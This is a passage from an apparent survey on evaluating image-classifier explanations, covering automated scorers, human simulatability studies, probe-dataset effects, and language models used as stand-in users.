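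JUPE tested answers to visual questions, not explanations of classifiers, so the 13 points can't be applied to CBX-Bench. The judge's task also differs, because in JUPE the explanation comes with an answer known to be true or false, while in CBX-Bench the judge scores the explanation itself. The council's other four members are newer than the Qwen and Gemma models in JUPE and may behave differently.

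Plausible text would change the CBX-Bench ranking only if it raised some methods' scores more than others. This could happen because some methods may produce more coherent lists of concepts, whether or not the concepts are in the picture. Karadag and colleagues could test this by adding a fake method to the benchmark. For each picture, a language model given neither the picture nor the classifier would write five sensible concepts for the predicted class. If the council ranked these lists near the top, its scores would reflect how well the words fit the class more than how well they fit the picture or the model.

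### When a predicted rating is useful

These scores have strong practical advantages. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained their scorer in about 17 minutes on one graphics processor, and a scoring run took 36 seconds. CBX-Bench uses small models that anyone can download, set to always pick the most likely next word. A researcher who submits the same explanations a year later should therefore get practically the same scores, whereas ratings from a new group of people would be less repeatable.

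The scores also measure something users care about. For example, LLEXICORP's volunteers found the explanation of the most relevant channel much more useful than the others, and a developer might want to find such differences without recruiting 21 people after every change.

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the scorer to compare heatmaps for CLIP classifiers of increasing size. For methods that rely on the classifier's internal activations, the scores fell as the classifiers grew, with the sharpest drop between the two smallest. These methods' heatmaps showed stray highlights in the background, which probably come from the way larger vision transformers store information. Methods that hide parts of the picture did not show the same decline. A developer who saw these scores could inspect the activation-based heatmaps, where the stray highlights are visible, or try another method.

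Both evaluators are opaque, but this matters less here than in systems that name a classifier's parts, because a developer can check predicted ratings by asking some people for theirs. The calibration methods for automatic judges apply directly, since the score is meant to predict those human ratings. A hospital would need its own raters for this, because neither study used medical explanations and Kazmierczak and colleagues expect their scorer to transfer poorly to specialised subjects.

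They suggest plotting predicted ratings against a separate measure of faithfulness, so that a method has to do well on both. A stricter version would first discard explanations that fail a test on the classifier and then use the predicted rating to choose among the rest. If all the remaining explanations look strange, the developer should still show one, because the classifier may be relying on something strange. Even then, a high rating would not show that users could predict what the classifier will do with the next picture.

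## Can non-expert users predict the classifier from its explanation?

If people can predict what a classifier will do with a new picture, that is a practical sign that they understand it. Researchers call this simulatability. To measure it, they show people explanations, ask them to guess the classifier's output, and count how often they are right. SURF tests whether simple arithmetic can recover the output from an explanation, while a simulatability study tests whether a person can. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) accordingly treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness.

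### A test that attractive explanations can fail

Suppose a classifier labels any dog-like animal on snow a wolf. An explanation that highlights the animal's muzzle looks sensible, but people who believe it will wrongly expect the classifier to recognise a husky on snow. An explanation that highlights the snow looks strange, but it leads people to predict correctly that the husky will be labelled a wolf. A plausible but unfaithful explanation should therefore do badly when people are tested on predicting the classifier's labels.

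The test pictures must include some that the classifier gets wrong. If it is right about all of them, people can predict its output by naming the animal themselves, and any explanation will seem to work. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) chose pictures for two of their three tasks so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. They also hid the explanations while people were guessing, because a heatmap that encoded the predicted label would otherwise get a perfect score without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

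A low score is harder to interpret, since people can fail either because the explanation is wrong or because they can't use it. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of the classifier's parameters would be entirely faithful, but nobody could use it to predict anything.

### Ticking concepts in photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran a study of this kind with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. On average, participants rated their experience of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5, between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Each of them worked through ten photographs of places:

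1. The participant saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones that were present.
2. For each of four scenes, such as "bedroom", a program added up the weights of the ticked concepts and displayed the total.
3. The participant chose the scene that they thought the classifier had predicted.

One of the paper's explanations for "bedroom" gives a bed a weight of +4.2, a windowpane +0.8 and a sofa −1.3. If a photograph shows all three, the correct total is 3.7. A participant who overlooks the sofa gets 5.0, and one who overlooks the bed gets −0.5.

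A fourth group saw no concepts. They saw ten example pictures that the classifier had assigned to a scene.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people ticked | Output predicted correctly | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

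Random guessing among four scenes would be right 25% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would have given the classifier's label the highest total, so anyone who ticked perfectly would have scored 100%. Participants got more than a third of the predictions wrong because they made mistakes in recognising the concepts.

For the three concept groups, accuracy is calculated by treating the scene with the highest total as the participant's prediction. It measures how well people could apply the explanation when a program did the arithmetic, and provides little evidence of what they learned about the classifier.

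The concept groups' five-point lead over people who saw example pictures could also easily be chance, because each group had about 31 people and individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations between 22 and 30 points. No group saw the photographs without an explanation, so we don't know whether any of the explanations helped.

Afterwards, participants saw a chart of how many of the classifier's predictions an explanation could reproduce with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose the version they preferred. Most chose 8 (28%), 16 (33%) or 32 (21%), and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit rests mostly on preference, since recognition was already getting worse at 16 concepts and no group had to work with 64. They add that developers might accept longer explanations than lay users would. The Neural Concept Verifier bases each prediction on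 32 concept scores, which is exactly the recommended limit.

### The same classifier, explained with different pictures

Many methods find out which concepts go with a prediction by running the classifier on a "probe dataset", a set of pictures in which people have labelled the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two such datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, and got very different explanations.

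The main concepts for a hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a cornfield, they were "field" and "plant" with ADE20K, while the list with Pascal included "tire" and "dog". Network Dissection also gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons that the researchers labelled with both datasets. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

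Part of the reason is that the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. An explanation can use only the concepts in its probe dataset, and it will reflect any concepts that happen to occur together there. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, although few datasets have concept labels.

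A lay user who sees only the finished explanation can't detect this problem. Someone who relied on Pascal's explanation would look for toys and roads in a picture of a hockey arena, and would probably guess wrong even if they recognised every concept.

### Concepts harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the classifier first recognises the toilet and the shower. To test whether this is realistic, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple concept detectors on the features of a pretrained network. They scored the detectors by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. Average precision is high when pictures that contain the concept rank above those that don't.

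The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. For the bird data that Koh and colleagues used, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of its five main concepts: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This goes a little too far, because a classifier that detects toilets, showers and bathtubs poorly might still recognise bathrooms well by combining all three. But the result is a good reason to doubt explanations that use hard-to-learn concepts until someone has tested them. One test the researchers suggest is to generate pictures with and without a toilet and compare the classifier's output.

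### Where heatmaps helped

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people to test heatmaps on three tasks. In each task, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's output and a heatmap, then guessed the output for seven new pictures without heatmaps. They did this three times. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, computed without the classifier, to check whether any coloured overlay made people pay more attention.

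The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests, calculated from the published results. The gradient map colours each pixel by how strongly the classifier's score responds to it, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over several noisy copies of the picture.

| What participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
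| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, and Grad-CAM made this easy to see. Finer saliency maps worked best for the leaves, which most people have no expectations about. None of the six methods in the study helped users predict the classifier on the fox images from ImageNet.

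Low faithfulness doesn't seem to explain the failure. Scores on a deletion test correlated at best weakly, and possibly negatively, with how much a heatmap helped people. Colin and colleagues found that a better predictor was how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. If the heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, the user knows where to look but not whether the classifier responds to the ears' shape, size or colour. A concept-based explanation might supply that information, though this study didn't test one.

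In an experiment described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps.

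### Three evaluations of the same heatmaps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME, which hides patches of the picture. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, 166 participants saw three pictures with heatmaps. They estimated how often the classifier was right about the class, then judged which of six more pictures it would label correctly.

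Each way of evaluating the heatmaps gave a different answer:

- **Ratings:** there was no significant difference in trust or satisfaction.
- **Predictions:** Grad-CAM did best. Its users' estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. They also misjudged 37% of the individual pictures, compared with 39% and 40%, although only the difference from LIME was significant.
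- **Mathematical measures:** Guided Backpropagation did best on four of seven, including the deletion test.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when random numbers replaced the weights in the classifier's higher layers. The mathematical measures therefore favoured a method that can be insensitive to much of what the classifier has learned, and neither trust nor satisfaction ratings revealed this.

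In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues trace much of the confusion to a lack of agreement about what heatmaps are for and which user questions they should answer. The participants in the study by Kares and colleagues were graduates in information or communication technology, so lay users might find the task harder. The study had no group without heatmaps, so Grad-CAM's advantage is only relative to the other two methods.

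### What happens when an explanation is partly wrong

Real explanation methods differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the classifier and its explanations. In the study, 200 people saw curves with a highlighted section. A simulated AI labelled each curve by whether a particular section contained a peak or a valley. The curves had so many other peaks and valleys that people needed the highlight to find the section that determined the label. The highlight covered exactly that section for one group and was shifted for the others, so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

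After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants guessed the AI's label for 20 new curves. They were right 69.0% of the time when the highlights were fully correct, 62.5% when they were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so participants did little better than chance with the two least faithful sets of highlights. The difference between the 100% and 85% conditions was too uncertain to interpret, so it is unclear whether small differences in faithfulness matter to users.

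Of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 80% of the labels right, while many others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the highlights without being able to say what they had learned, so correct predictions are incomplete evidence of understanding.

Participants judged their own understanding poorly. When the highlights were 55% correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did hardly better than chance. This is a reason to be cautious about the ratings that PASTA predicts. To keep participants from relying on visual intuition, the study used curves, so its percentages may not apply to photographs, where people can often guess the label without help.

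### A short explanation or a complete one

Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between completeness and understandability. For example, the "bedroom" explanation from Ramaswamy and colleagues contains 37 concepts, and the eight largest weights make up only about half of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. A user who saw only those eight would have a manageable list but would miss 29 smaller influences that together count for about as much. Fitting new weights to the eight concepts would recover some of what is lost, but not all.

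Limiting an explanation to familiar words can also make it less accurate. Users can spot a bed more easily than a sconce (a lamp fixed to a wall), but an explanation that omits sconces is less accurate if the classifier uses them. Longer explanations aren't always more faithful, as Kumar and Ahuja found for most of the methods they tested with SURF.

Extra information can sometimes make an explanation easier to use. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions about things like the quality of a wine. Some explanations showed only how important each property was, and others also showed which way it pushed the decision. Everyone settled on adding up the evidence when the explanation included the direction. When it didn't, students tried several strategies, including some poor ones, and some gave up on the explanation. A concept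 list with plus and minus signs is therefore probably better for lay users than a simpler one that shows only importance.

### Reasons to contest or an account of the model

Some lay users may not need to predict the classifier. If it labels a mole benign because of an "even border", the patient can look at the mole, or ask a doctor to look, and object that the border is ragged. To do this, the patient needs to understand what an even border is, but not how neural networks work. On this view, which fits Hendricks and colleagues' case for justifications, a good explanation gives people a claim about the picture that they can check and dispute.

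The opposing view is that people need an accurate account of the model, because otherwise they may dispute the wrong thing. If the classifier relied on the colour of the surrounding skin, arguing about the border would neither explain the error nor prevent the next one. The patient also wouldn't know that the classifier relied on skin colour, and so couldn't object to it.

An accurate explanation helps only if people can recognise a bad reason. Müller and Klausing (2026) tested this in *When more precision is worse* by showing 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated classifier labelled each situation dangerous or not dangerous. The explanation was five other pictures that supposedly activated the classifier in the same way. If all five shared a feature with the original photograph, such as the person's distance from the tracks, the classifier was using that feature.

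Participants rated the classifier 60.1 on a 100-point scale when the five pictures kept the distance the same, and 48.5 when the distance varied. This makes sense, since distance is relevant to danger. Participants should have rated the classifier lower when the scenery behind the person stayed the same, because scenery is irrelevant to danger. They rated it 55.0 in that case and 53.6 when the scenery varied, a difference that was not significant. 40 participants showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same scenery, and 5 preferred varied scenery. An instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could be a bad sign.

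Participants may not have noticed the repeated background, or they may have noticed and not minded. Either way, the explanation contained evidence of a flaw, and most of them didn't count it against the classifier. A sentence such as "this classifier also relies on the background" might have worked better than leaving people to infer this from five pictures.

The choice between the two views depends on what the user can do with the explanation. A reason is worth contesting if someone will reconsider the decision when the reason turns out to be false. In a concept bottleneck model, correcting a concept score can change the prediction directly. But a patient deciding whether to trust the classifier with the next mole needs to know about the skin colour, so a reason they can dispute is not enough.

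### Language models as the guessers

Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 on their study. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues replaced the people with language models and ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for about $7. The classifiers in ConSim sort texts, such as short biographies by profession, but the same procedure could apply to images:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some settings, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
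2. It sees examples with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of the classifier's outputs that the language model predicts correctly. Scores from GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models put the methods for finding concepts in nearly the same order. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one language model, but all three could differ from people in the same way. Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would produce a similar ranking.

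Another result also suggested that the language model wasn't using the explanations. They made no reliable difference when the model was given the real class names. They helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0" to stop the model from doing the classification itself.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that both versions can mislead. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a language model that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Given only the class names, with no examples or explanations, the language model scored above 70% on several datasets. On those datasets, it must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

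The quality of the explanation made little difference in this version. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods got the same average score, 71.2%.

The researchers hid the class names and tested an "explanation" that used those names as concepts. It gave the language model the link between Class_0 and "surgeon", but no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. It still beat every real method. These experiments used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones might do better.

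The same weakness can affect images. *WeNLEX* (2026), a system that explains a chest X-ray classifier in words, uses a vision-language model in place of a human reader. For one measure, this model judges whether a diagnosis is present in the explanation text. A text that only stated the diagnosis would pass. *WeNLEX* also measures how well the model does with the image alone, which at least shows how much it could have guessed without the text.

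Before a language model can stand in for lay users, it must be shown to succeed and fail where they do. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attempted this kind of check for tables of data, using simulated users with limited memory and previously observed strategies. After being fitted to the answers of 335 people, the simulated users had average accuracies close to the human ones. Ordinary machine learning models were worse stand-ins. On income data, two of the three predicted the AI better than people did when neither had explanations, and all three did worse than people when explanations showed the direction of each input's influence. Bin Rawshan and colleagues still say that firm conclusions require real users.

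For image classifiers, human results already exist for checking whether a simulated user behaves like real ones. To match them, the simulated user should benefit from Grad-CAM with the huskies but not with the foxes. Given the photographs from Ramaswamy and colleagues, it should overlook more concepts as the list grows from 8 to 32. A multimodal language model that ticked all 32 concepts correctly would predict the classifier's output every time, so the explanation would look perfectly usable even though people using it were right only 63.6% of the time.
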